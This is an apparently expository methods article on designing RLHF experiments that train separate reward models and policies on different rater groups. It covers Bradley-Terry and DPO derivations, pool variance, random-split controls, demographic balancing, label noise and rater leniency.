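# Training parallel reward models and policies on separate rater pools: how to tell group effects from training noise

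## How ratings become a trained model, and what is being compared

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model using people's judgements of its responses. People read two or more responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer, and training then makes the model more likely to write responses of the preferred kind. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes RLHF as one stage of post-training, the work that follows a model's initial training on large amounts of text. RLHF usually comes after a stage that teaches the model to follow instructions.

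OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to judge responses for its InstructGPT models. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) acknowledged that their procedure fitted the model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly those contractors and the researchers themselves. Other raters might have produced a different model.

Suppose a hundred liberals and a hundred conservatives judge the same responses to the same prompts. An experimenter trains one model on each group's judgements, asks both models the same new questions, and compares their answers. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) reports an experiment of this general kind, with raters in the United States and Germany. Whether a difference between the two models can be credited to the raters' politics depends on what happens between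 the raters and the finished model, and on how often the experimenter has repeated the whole procedure.

### From a choice to a reward

A rater's judgement enters training as a preference pair consisting of a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) adds the rater's identity to each record as a fourth entry. An experiment on groups needs this entry because the dataset can't be split by rater without it.

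Some interfaces ask raters to choose between two responses, while others ask them to score each response or rank several. Ouyang and colleagues had people rank four to nine responses at a time. A ranking of $K$ responses yields $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so four responses yield six pairs and nine yield 36. Lambert describes a simple way to convert scores into pairs, which is to match the highest-scored response with a randomly chosen lower-scored one.

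These conversions lose information. A rater who finds response 1 slightly clearer and a rater who finds response 2 offensive are both recorded as preferring response 1. The conversions can also make a dataset seem to contain more independent opinions than it does, since thirty-six pairs from one person still reflect only that person's opinion. Ouyang and colleagues found that pairs from a single ranking were so strongly correlated that their reward model overfitted when they shuffled the pairs together as separate items.

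The reward model turns pairs into scores. It is usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, $r(x,y)$, for a prompt and a response. The Bradley-Terry model, an older statistical model of paired comparisons, connects these scores to choices. It gives the probability that a rater prefers response 1 to response 2 as

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

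Equal scores mean a 50% chance, a gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big)\big].$$

The probabilities depend only on the gaps between scores, so adding the same constant to every score for a given prompt doesn't change them. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that it doesn't change the best policy either. So if one group's reward model gives a response a 3 and the other group's gives it a 1, the difference is meaningless. We can only compare the gap that each model puts between two responses to the same prompt.

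Suppose that, for some prompt, 70% of group A prefers response 1 and only 40% of group B does. Write $p$ for the share who prefer response 1 and $d$ for the reward gap in its favour. The average loss over the group is

$$-p\log\sigma(d) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-d).$$

Its slope with respect to $d$ is $\sigma(d)-p$, so the loss is lowest where $\sigma(d)=p$, that is, at

$$d = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The reward gap is the log odds of preferring response 1. Group A's reward model should settle on a gap of ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85, and group B's on ln(0.4/0.6) = −0.41, so the two models disagree about which response is better. If the experimenter had merged equal numbers of raters from the two groups, 55% would have preferred response 1 and the gap would have been 0.20, a weak preference that most of group B does not share.

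The 0.85 reflects how many people chose response 1, not how much they cared about the choice. It is also an idealisation, because a real reward model is trained on few votes for any one pair and has to fit all its prompts with one set of parameters. The gap it gives this pair therefore depends partly on how people judged similar ones. Where every rater agrees, the formula gives an infinite gap, and only limited training keeps the fitted gap finite. According to Lambert, the usual practice is to train for a single pass through the data to avoid overfitting.

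### From a reward to a policy

The policy is the language model whose responses the experimenter actually wants to change. In the classic recipe it writes a response, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Pushed too far, this goes wrong. The reward model is accurate only for text resembling its training data, and the policy can drift towards text that scores well and reads badly. The objective therefore includes a penalty for moving away from the starting point:

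$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the base model, the language model from which the policy's training started. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over responses that the policy writes. It is zero when the two models assign identical probabilities. A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to its base model, which also limits how much a given reward gap can change its behaviour. Lambert calls this penalty the most popular way of limiting how far a policy moves from its base model as of 2026.

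Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, gets from pairs to policy without a separate reward model. It starts from the fact that the penalised objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

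$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The awkward term is the last one, because computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible response. But it depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another, and the Bradley-Terry model needs nothing except such differences. Putting the expression for $r$ into the reward model's loss leaves a loss on the policy itself:

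$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

The quantity inside $\sigma$ is again a reward gap, but computed from the policy's own probabilities. In the example above, training on group A's pairs would move this gap towards 0.85, and training on group B's would move it towards −0.41.

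Basic DPO trains the policy only on responses that raters saw. With a reward model, the policy also learns from the scores of responses that nobody rated, so a comparison of groups depends on how each group's reward model generalizes its raters' preferences to new text. Using a reward model also means training two models in sequence, and both stages add random variation.

### The quantity that the experiment should estimate

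An arm is one condition of the experiment. All training on group A's ratings is one arm, and all training on group B's ratings is another. A rater pool is the set of people whose ratings make up one dataset, such as the hundred liberals who happened to sign up. A different hundred liberals would be a different pool from the same group. The seed is the number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the order of the examples and the initial values of any new weights. A run is one complete training of a reward model or policy, with one dataset and one seed.

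The question was about liberals and conservatives, and these two hundred people matter only as samples of them. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, make a similar distinction for trained models. A test of a single model supports conclusions about that artifact, they argue, and it is not always clear that those conclusions hold for the procedure that produced it. They summarise a procedure by its average performance over seeds. The same average can take in raters as well. Let $Y(P,s)$ be some measured behaviour of the policy that results from pool $P$ and seed $s$, say the share of test prompts that it refuses to answer. The group effect is then

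$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_{P\sim A,\;s}\big[Y(P,s)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{P\sim B,\;s}\big[Y(P,s)\big],$$

with new raters from each group and new seeds in every term of the average, and the same prompts, responses, base model and training settings in both arms.

Lambert advises teams to run several seeds on their best settings to get the strongest model they can, which is ordinary practice and sensible for a product. But comparing groups by their best runs would replace the mean in the definition with a maximum, and would tend to favor whichever arm had more attempts.

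Now take the experiment as first described, with one model per group. Between the first model and the second, the group changes, the pool changes and the seed changes, all at once. Each result is its group's average, plus a deviation $u$ for the pool, plus a deviation $e$ for the run, so the observed difference is

$$Y_A - Y_B = \Delta + (u_A-u_B) + (e_A-e_B).$$

Suppose that one model refuses 12% of the test prompts and the other 9%. The group effect could account for all three points, or there could be no group effect, with two points due to the particular raters in each pool and one to the seeds. The data would not show which. Testing both models on more prompts would not help, because that only measures $Y_A$ and $Y_B$ more precisely.

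*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) points out that ranking two training recipes by one score each assumes that a second run of the first recipe would return the same score. Repeating the training with new seeds tests that assumption, and averaging over the repeats shrinks the $e$ terms. But if every repeat uses the same two datasets, $u_A$ and $u_B$ stay unchanged. Estimating their size requires at least a second pool from the same group. The random-split control applies this idea by comparing models trained on random halves of one group.

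The $u$ terms can be large when pools are small. On the earlier prompt, 70% of group A and 40% of group B prefer response 1. If we draw ten raters from each group, the most likely number from group A who prefer response 1 is seven, but six and eight are not much less likely, and they would give a fitted gap of 0.41 or 1.39 instead of 0.85. In about 12% of such draws, group A's pool has no more supporters of response 1 than group B's. Using many prompts averages out some of this sampling error, but not the error from a pool that happens to contain unusually strict raters, because they will be strict on every prompt.

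A difference between two arms may have four explanations other than a group effect. The experimenter may have drawn raters who are not typical of their group. One run may have produced an unusual model because of its seed. The data may differ for reasons unrelated to taste, such as one group skipping more items and so supplying fewer pairs or a different mix of prompts. The training budget may also differ, in either the number of updates or their size. Sana and colleagues note that update size can vary with the training data even when the number of updates is equal.

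## Assigning raters to pools

In a drug trial, researchers assign the drug at random, so the patients who get it differ beforehand from the others only by chance. Researchers comparing rater groups can't assign a person's politics or gender, so liberal and conservative raters may also differ in age, schooling and country. Researchers can still randomize most other things: which liberals take part, which pool each of them joins, which prompts they judge, when they work, and the order in which the models train.

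### What to leave to chance

Random sampling makes the raters typical of the list from which the experimenter drew them, and that list is usually a vendor's workforce. OpenAI narrowed its list further. Ouyang and colleagues hired contractors who did well on a screening test, which measured, among other things, how well they spotted harmful outputs. Liberals hired in the same way would represent liberals who work for the vendor and pass the test. If the test turned away different kinds of people in each group, it would alter the comparison. (Sortition, the drawing of panels by lot to match a whole population, aims at a wider target.)

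The experimenter then shuffles each group's list and deals the names into pools. If the first fifty people to sign up formed one pool and the last fifty another, the pools would differ in eagerness as well as by chance, and the spread between them would overstate pool variance.

All of a person's ratings should go into the same pool. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) divides each item's annotators into two halves, estimates the best achievable accuracy from one half, and scores classifiers on the other, so that the estimate doesn't fit the quirks of the people who produced it. The split uses a fixed seed, which rater pools also need so that nobody can redraw them after seeing the results. But because the paper splits annotators separately for each item, one person can fall into different halves for different texts. In a pool experiment,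 this would put a strict rater's ratings in both pools and hide the variation that the experimenter wants to measure.

Prompts should also be assigned to raters at random. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, describe the problem when people write their own. Medical experts ask about niche topics, receive answers full of jargon, and also like such answers more than other people do. The rater's expertise affects both the prompt and the preference, so the data mix the effect of who rated with the effect of what they rated. Random assignment removes the link between rater and prompt, so the experts, who still like jargon, judge the same kinds of answers as everyone else.

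*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) presents a dataset in which 3,603 raters from five countries first judged responses to pre-specified prompts and then wrote prompts of their own. The judgments on pre-specified prompts are safer for comparing groups. The median rater completed 26 conversations, but the busiest completed 249. In a pool of 50 where everyone else completed 26, the busiest rater would supply about a sixth of the conversations.

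In *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, Zhang and Çöltekin (2026) suggest supplementing randomly assigned items with a shared set, including disputed cases, that every rater labels. People can be especially sensitive to texts that attack their own group, and random assignment may give them few such texts.

If all of group A's models train in May and all of group B's in June, the effect of any software update between the two becomes part of the measured difference between the groups. Shuffling the run order across groups prevents this, but it is easy to forget.

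### The group's ratings or the trait itself

These steps support the claim that training on this group's ratings changes the model, which is all a company choosing between two workforces needs to know. The claim that the raters' politics caused the change needs more evidence, because liberals and conservatives also differ in age, education, country and much else.

Suppose that 60% of the liberal raters and 40% of the conservative raters have a degree, and that 70% of graduates and 50% of non-graduates prefer the more detailed of two responses, whatever their politics. Then 62% of the liberals and 58% of the conservatives prefer it, and the two reward models should learn reward gaps between the two responses of 0.49 and 0.32. The groups' ratings do produce different models, but the difference comes from education and not from politics.

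The experimenter can balance education across the two groups by recruiting equal shares of graduates or by weighting raters. If 60% of the liberals are graduates, counting each graduate 0.83 times and each non-graduate 1.25 times brings the graduate share to half. If 40% of the conservatives are graduates, swapping the two weights brings their share to half as well. In training, each rater's weight multiplies the loss on that rater's pairs.

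Weighting costs precision. Raters with weights $w_i$ carry roughly as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

equally weighted ones. For 60 graduates and 40 others, weighted to equal shares, that is 96 out of 100. For 90 graduates and 10 others it is 36, because ten people now stand in for half the group. If a group contains no non-graduates, weighting can't help.

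It is not fully clear which traits matter most. Zhang and Çöltekin trained a model to predict hate speech and toxicity labels from the text and the annotator's traits. They then compared how often each annotator's 50 nearest neighbours in the model's internal space shared a given trait with how often chance would predict. The ratio was highest for education in both datasets, at 2.6 and 2.9, while for race it was 1.2 and 1.4.

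That is a reason to balance on education, but I-don't-share-your-trait comparisons of this kind favour traits with many categories.

The ratio can't exceed one divided by the chance rate, so its maximum is about 4.1 for education in the hate speech data and about 1.5 for race. Gender ranks above education in both datasets when the measure is the share of the possible rise above chance. The model also received the traits as input, so some clustering by trait was inevitable. Balancing the pools on several traits is safer than relying on the ranking.

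Balancing can also remove part of the difference under study. If religious belief is part of what makes many people conservative, for example, an experimenter who balances the groups on religion ends up comparing liberals with unusually secular conservatives. Age is a safer choice, since a person's politics can't change their age. Even with careful balancing, the groups may differ in something that nobody recorded. Attributing an effect to the trait therefore requires assuming that no such difference caused it, an assumption that isn't needed to attribute the effect to the group's ratings.

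### Three layouts

Suppose 400 raters are available, 200 from each group. The simplest layout puts each group in a single pool. This shows how models trained on the two pools' data differ, but it doesn't measure pool variance.

Dealing each group into four pools requires no extra raters:

| Group | Pool 1 | Pool 2 | Pool 3 | Pool 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 200 liberals | A1: 50 raters | A2: 50 raters | A3: 50 raters | A4: 50 raters |
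| B: 200 conservatives | B1: 50 raters | B2: 50 raters | B3: 50 raters | B4: 50 raters |

Each pool supplies its own dataset, and each dataset trains its own reward model and policy, ideally with more than one seed. Three kinds of comparison are then possible:

| Comparison | Possible pairs of pools | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| One pool, two seeds | none needed | the seed |
| Two pools from one group, such as A1 and A3 | 12 | the raters drawn and the seed |
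| One pool from each group, such as A1 and B1 | 16 | the group, the raters drawn and the seed |

Suppose the models in the earlier example, which refuse 12% and 9% of test prompts, were trained on pools A1 and B1. Suppose also that the other liberal pools give 9%, 13% and 10%, and the other conservative pools 11%, 7% and 9%. An experimenter with only A1 and B1 would report that liberal ratings raise refusals by three percentage points, while one with only A2 and B2 would report that they lower refusals by two. Across all eight pools, the liberal average is 11% and the conservative average is 9%, a difference of two points with a standard error of about 1.2. Two pools from the same group differ by 2.2 points on average, so the evidence for a group effect is weak. The number of pools needed to determine whether there is a group effect depends on the pool variance.

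The third layout, the random-split control, randomly divides one group of raters in half, trains a separate reward model and policy for each half, and runs the final test on both policies. Any difference between the policies must come from which raters were in each half or from training. Comparing only the reward models would miss any variation that policy training adds.

The eight-pool layout already contains such controls, because A1 and A2 are random portions of one group. An experimenter who can run only one pool per group could add a split of one group, but each half has to be as large as the pools in the main comparison. Two halves of 100 raters each differ more, on average, than two pools of 200 would, so they would exaggerate the noise in the main comparison. A single split also gives only one sample of the chance difference, so a small gap between the halves may itself be luck.

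If the experimenter balances the real pools on age or education, the control pools need the same balancing, because it makes pools more alike than a plain shuffle would. To balance on education, for example, the experimenter assigns graduates and non-graduates separately, so that every pool gets its share of each.

Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, used a similar control with models that predict toxicity labels. They had 111,780 labels from 5,002 annotators. The baseline model had a separate output layer for each annotator, and a second version added layers shared by annotators of the same gender, age band, education or sexual orientation. A third version kept the shared layers but shuffled the annotators among groups of the same relative sizes, so the groups no longer matched the real traits. The real groups did no better than the shuffled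 ones. On a scale where 100 is perfect, scores on men's labels averaged 67.7 with real gender groups and 67.6 with shuffled ones, and scores on women's labels averaged 62.3 and 62.4.

Without the shuffled version, a gain from the real groups could have come from the extra layers alone. But the null result doesn't rule out a group effect on a trained model. Each annotator already had a personal layer, which left little for the group layers to add. A trait may also barely predict one person's ratings yet shift the average of two hundred people, which is what a pool's reward model learns.

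### Testing on raters left out of training

OpenAI ran an early test of how much the choice of raters matters for reward models. Ouyang and colleagues split their labelers into five groups with roughly equal amounts of comparison data. They trained 6-billion-parameter reward models on four groups and tested them on the fifth, rotating the groups and using three seeds. The models predicted the choices of labelers in their training set with 72.4 ± 0.4% accuracy and those of held-out labelers with 69.6 ± 0.9%. (The paper's appendix attaches the labels "inter-" and "intra-group" in an order that suggests the reverse, but the main text is clear.)

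The 2.8-point drop is small, which suggests that the reward models learned mostly preferences that the labelers shared. But all five groups came from the same workforce, so the test covered only new labelers of the same kind. Any two training sets also shared three of their four groups, which would make their reward models more alike than models trained on separate pools. OpenAI didn't train policies by pool in this test, so the test doesn't measure how much different raters would have changed the finished model's responses.

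In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, with the kind of output layer that reward models use, to predict 2,614 annotators' individual ratings of intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety and sentiment. When the same annotators appeared in the training and test data, adding their age, gender, race and education improved the predictions, and adding an ID number improved them much more. When the test annotators were new, the traits gave negligible gains. These results were averaged over 30 seeds, so an unlucky run can't explain this. The gains for annotators seen in training came mainly from people with unusual combinations of traits, which effectively identified them as individuals.

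This bears on a dispute about the toxicity data used in the 2023 experiment. On a sample of the same data, Zhang and Çöltekin found that a model using combinations of traits reached an F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) of 0.65, compared with 0.54 for a model with a separate output for each annotator. They split training and test data by text, so most annotators could appear in both, and they didn't test a version with shuffled traits. Their full combinations may therefore have helped the model recognise individuals. A test on new annotators, with a shuffled control, would show whether the gain came from that or from what annotators with the same traits have in common.

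Research on personalised reward models now also often holds out some users from training. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) and *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) learn a set of shared reward functions from some users, then adapt the mixture of those functions to unseen users from a few of their choices. This tests fast adaptation, whereas OpenAI's reward models had no data from the held-out labelers.

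### Which groups to compare, and when

Training sixteen or more models is expensive, so it makes sense to start with groups known to disagree. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) reports on HUMAINE, in which 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom chatted with pairs of anonymous models, drawn from a set of 28, and chose between them. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the United Kingdom, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older.

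Age groups also differ in politics and ethnicity, so Petrova and colleagues estimated all three together. In their model, a rater's leaning towards model $i$ over model $j$ is

$$\eta = (\theta_i-\theta_j) + \frac{1}{\sqrt{3}}\sum_{t}\,(u_{i,t}-u_{j,t}),$$

where $\theta$ is a model's general appeal, $t$ runs over age, ethnicity and politics, and $u_{i,t}$ is the adjustment for the rater's group on that trait. This does by calculation what balancing does by recruitment. Because the adjustments simply add up, the model has no term for a taste peculiar to, say, young conservatives, and the study left out gender and education.

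The larger doubt is that HUMAINE's participants chose their own topics, so the age result may have the problem that Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe. If older people asked more about health, a model that is good on health would rise in their ranking even if every age group had the same preferences. Age is still the best candidate of the three, and an experiment with randomly assigned prompts could check the result. Before any training, an inexpensive pilot could have both groups rate the same pairs and compare the disagreement between groups with the disagreement between random halves of one group.

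The prompts also have to give people something to disagree about. HUMAINE's participants declared a tie in 65% of comparisons on trust, ethics and safety, but in only 10% when choosing an overall winner. Ordinary conversations seem to have given them little basis for judging safety, so an experiment on safety preferences needs prompts that raise safety issues.

Both groups should do their rating in the same period. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that stress, distressing material and other working conditions can shift what raters prefer. If a fraction $f$ of ratings comes from people in such a state, and the state changes the probability of preferring response 1 by $\delta$, the overall probability moves from $p_0$ to

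$$\bar p = p_0 + f\delta.$$

Collecting more ratings under the same conditions does not change $f\delta$. As an illustration, $f=0.2$ and $\delta=0.15$ would raise a probability of 50% to 53% and the fitted reward gap from 0 to 0.12. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, and most of the evidence they cite on strain comes from content moderation, where workers review harmful material.

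Having liberals and conservatives rate in the same weeks under the same conditions takes little effort. If liberals rate in March and conservatives in June, anything that changes in between, such as the workload or the news, affects only one arm. When both groups rate at the same time, a change that affects them equally will largely cancel when the experimenter compares the arms. Differences between vendors won't cancel if each group works for a different one, and neither will conditions that affect the two groups differently.

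Shared conditions also reduce the amount of independent information in a pool. For clusters of $n$ raters whose answers have a correlation of $\rho$ within a cluster, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk divide the number of raters by $1+(n-1)\rho$. In their invented example, 1,000 raters in clusters of 200 with $\rho=0.1$ count as about 48 independent raters. At the same correlation, a pool of 50 people from one team would count as about 8.5. Nobody has measured this correlation among RLHF raters, but even so, spreading each vendor's workers over all of a group's pools keeps a team's shared habits from looking like pool variance.

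With timestamps and rater identities, an experimenter can check some of this. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest controlling for prompt topic and looking for preferences that drift within a session or over calendar time, and for many raters changing at once when guidelines change. An experimenter can also show raters some of the same pairs again weeks later. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes scoring raters on this kind of consistency and giving less weight to unreliable ones. Such weighting needs care in group comparisons, because it changes whose preferences represent a group if that group's inconsistent raters also have different tastes.

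## Matching the data that each pool supplies

If one pool rates medical advice and the other rates poems, their reward models will differ even if the raters have the same values. The cleanest design makes the two datasets identical except for the labels. Both pools judge the same pairs of responses, the same number of people from each pool judge each pair, and all raters use the same instructions and interface.

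*Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) used a design close to this one to study screen layouts. The researchers randomly assigned 917 annotators in the United States to five versions of a labelling task. Each version had 179 to 189 annotators and covered the same 3,000 tweets, with three annotators labelling each tweet. One version asked about hate speech and offensive language on a single screen. The others put the two questions on separate screens or had annotators answer one question for all their tweets before starting the other.

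Annotators called 51.6% of tweets offensive on the single screen and 59.0% when they judged all their tweets for offensive language first. Kern and colleagues then trained a separate model on the labels from each of the five versions. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the single-screen model's predictions of offensive language agreed with those of the other four at 0.68 to 0.75, while the other four agreed among themselves at 0.86 to 0.90. The study had no random-split control, so some of this gap may come from which annotators got which version. But if liberals and conservatives worked on different vendors' screens, researchers could easily mistake a gap of this kind for a group effect.

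Raters given the same instructions may still interpret the task differently. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* gives the example of "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. If each reading is more common in a different group, the reward models will differ because of how raters understood the word. More specific instructions reduce the problem, as does asking a sample of raters from each group to explain their choices.

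The pools need to match in both the number of ratings and the number of raters, because 2,000 ratings from 20 people reflect each person's quirks much more than 2,000 ratings from 200 people do. Giving every rater the same number of items also gives them equal weight. Where that isn't possible, the experimenter can divide the weight of each rating by the number of ratings its rater supplied.

### Noisy labels and weak preferences

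Two datasets can match in all these respects and still differ in how carefully people filled them in. Suppose that 80% of each group truly prefers response 1. Group A's raters always record their choice correctly, but group B's click the wrong response 10% of the time. If $p$ is the true share and $\varepsilon$ the rate of flipped labels, the observed share is

$$q = p(1-\varepsilon) + (1-p)\varepsilon.$$

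In group B, the share of labels favoring response 1 is 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74. The fitted reward gap is ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 for group A and ln(0.74/0.26) = 1.05 for group B. Group B therefore appears to like response 1 less than group A does, although the two groups have the same taste.

Flips shrink strong preferences the most. At the same 10% rate, the gap drops from 4.60 to 2.11 for a pair on which 99% of raters agree, but only from 0.41 to 0.32 for a pair on which 60% agree. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) instead simulates noise by dividing every reward difference by a "temperature". Doubling the temperature halves every gap, so people who labelled a pair correctly 90% of the time would do so only 75% of the time. Temperature better describes raters who can't see small differences, while flips better describe raters who make accidental mistakes.

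Neither kind of noise can turn a majority into a minority if people are wrong less than half the time. If group A's raters mostly prefer response 1 and group B's mostly prefer response 2, and the samples are large enough, carelessness can't explain the difference. Allison (1999), in *Comparing Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups*, makes the same point about logistic regression, which has the same mathematical form as the Bradley-Terry model. In data on 301 male and 177 female biochemists, each published article seemed to raise the odds of promotion by about 8% for men and 4% for women. But logistic coefficients shrink when unmeasured factors matter more, and women's careers may have varied more. Once Allison allowed for that, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

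Allison's remedy is to assume that at least one effect is equal in both groups and use it to rescale the others. Researchers could do the same for rater pools with anchor pairs, on which the groups should agree, such as a correct and an incorrect answer to a sum. If group B's gaps also shrink on the anchors, noise is the likely cause. The anchors should be about as one-sided as the pairs of interest, because flips affect strong preferences more.

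Accuracy is a poor way to detect noise. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, flipped labels in four public preference datasets and trained reward models of several sizes on the results. With 30% of labels flipped, 13 of 16 combinations of model and dataset kept at least 90% of their peak accuracy, though one fell to 79%. The models did become less confident, with predicted probabilities moving closer to 50%. An experimenter who checks only accuracy could therefore miss that one group's preferences look weak because its labels are noisier.

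Label noise also means that two arms with equal numbers of ratings can hold unequal amounts of information. Recovering the true 80% with the same precision takes about 1.9 times as many ratings when 10% of the labels are flipped. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes simulated training on 300,000 comparisons, 33.6% of which differed from their noiseless labels. Models trained on the noisy labels followed the same trend as those trained on clean labels but fitted it less tightly, and the paper suggests that averaging out the noise takes more comparisons.

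An experimenter who knows the flip rate can correct for it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a version of DPO with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y^+,y^-) - \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y^-,y^+)}{1-2\varepsilon},$$

where the second term is the ordinary loss with the labels swapped. Averaged over group B's labels, the weight on "response 1 is better" becomes (0.74 − 0.10)/0.80 = 0.80, and the gap returns to 1.39. Each arm needs its own $\varepsilon$, and a wrong value for one of them creates a false difference. A rougher check is to flip some of the cleaner group's labels on purpose and see whether the difference between the arms disappears.

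### Lenient raters and repeat ratings

Suppose raters score responses from 1 to 7 and the experimenter turns the scores into pairs. A strict rater gives two responses 5 and 3. A slightly more lenient one gives them 6 and 4, which yields the same preference pair. But a very lenient rater gives both a 7, which yields a tie. If this happens in 30% of a group's comparisons and the experimenter breaks ties by coin toss, an 80% preference becomes 71% and the gap falls from 1.39 to 0.90. Discarding the ties preserves the gap but leaves the group with 30% fewer pairs.

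Keeping only strong preferences causes a related problem, because a group that says "much better" more readily will supply more pairs. Asking people to choose between two responses, with no scores and no option to tie, avoids most of these effects.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) suggests that rater leniency may have little effect on a reward model's accuracy. Reward models trained on systematically shifted labels averaged 0.81 to 0.85 accuracy on a standard benchmark, compared with 0.84 without noise. Random labels lowered accuracy more. But accuracy can hold steady while the gaps between rewards shrink, so these results don't show that the rewards stayed the same.

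Groups can differ in more than overall leniency. In *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) studied harm scores from 0 to 4 that people of different ages, genders and ethnicities gave to AI-generated images. For each score, they calculated how often trained raters following written guidelines had called the image unsafe. Higher scores from East Asian and Latinx raters were the least reliable sign that an image was more likely to have been called unsafe, though these raters separated safe from unsafe images about as well as others did. When the standard was the rest of the crowd instead of the guidelines, Black raters ranked lowest on both measures. A group can therefore look noisy because its members disagree with the chosen standard.

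To separate a rater's leniency from the content, researchers can use a Rasch model, a type of model from educational testing. *Rating the Raters* (2026) applies one to hate speech ratings:

$$\log r = \theta - \delta - \alpha - \tau_k.$$

Here $r$ is the odds of giving score $k$ rather than the next one down, $\theta$ is how hateful the comment is, $\delta$ is the difficulty of the question, $\tau_k$ is the threshold for that score, and $\alpha$ is the rater's severity (a rater with a low $\alpha$ flags content more readily). Estimating $\alpha$ requires raters to share items, which is another reason to give both pools the same items. If conservatives flag less content than liberals, $\alpha$ alone doesn't show whether they use the scale more leniently or see less harm. A difference of the same size on every item suggests that the groups use the scale differently, and one that appears only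 on certain topics suggests that their values differ.

Repeat ratings help to measure both noise and leniency, because a lenient rater gives high scores both times and a careless one gives scores that vary. The difference between a rater's two scores for an item estimates noise, and the rater's average, compared with other people's on the same items, estimates leniency. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) had people rate how similar two responses were. It reversed the order of the responses on the repeats, which keeps a habit of favouring the left-hand response from looking like consistency. The study also included pairs of identical responses to catch inattention, and people gave 31 of 32 such pairs the top similarity score.

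For choices between two responses, suppose that a rater's preference is stable and that each label has an independent chance $\varepsilon$ of being wrong. The two labels agree if both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate is

$$a = (1-\varepsilon)^2 + \varepsilon^2, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad \varepsilon = \frac{1-\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}.$$

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged 75 pairs again after three days and preferred the same response in 51 (68%), which implies a flip rate of 20%. Agreement was 74% where people had first called a response "much better" (a flip rate of 15%) and 59% where they had called it "slightly better" (a flip rate of 29%). These flip rates are probably overestimates, since changing to "about the same" also counted as disagreement. With only 75 repeats, the overall flip rate could be from about 12% to 31%, so comparing two groups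 would require several hundred repeats from each.

Some evidence suggests that noisier raters are also more lenient. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of 100 annotators rated prompts 13 points less harmful on a 100-point scale than the more consistent half. Part of this may be a ceiling effect, since people who rate nearly everything close to 100 have little room to contradict themselves. Demographic traits explained almost none of the inconsistency. Demographic groups may therefore have similar noise levels, but one dataset of this size can't establish that for other tasks.

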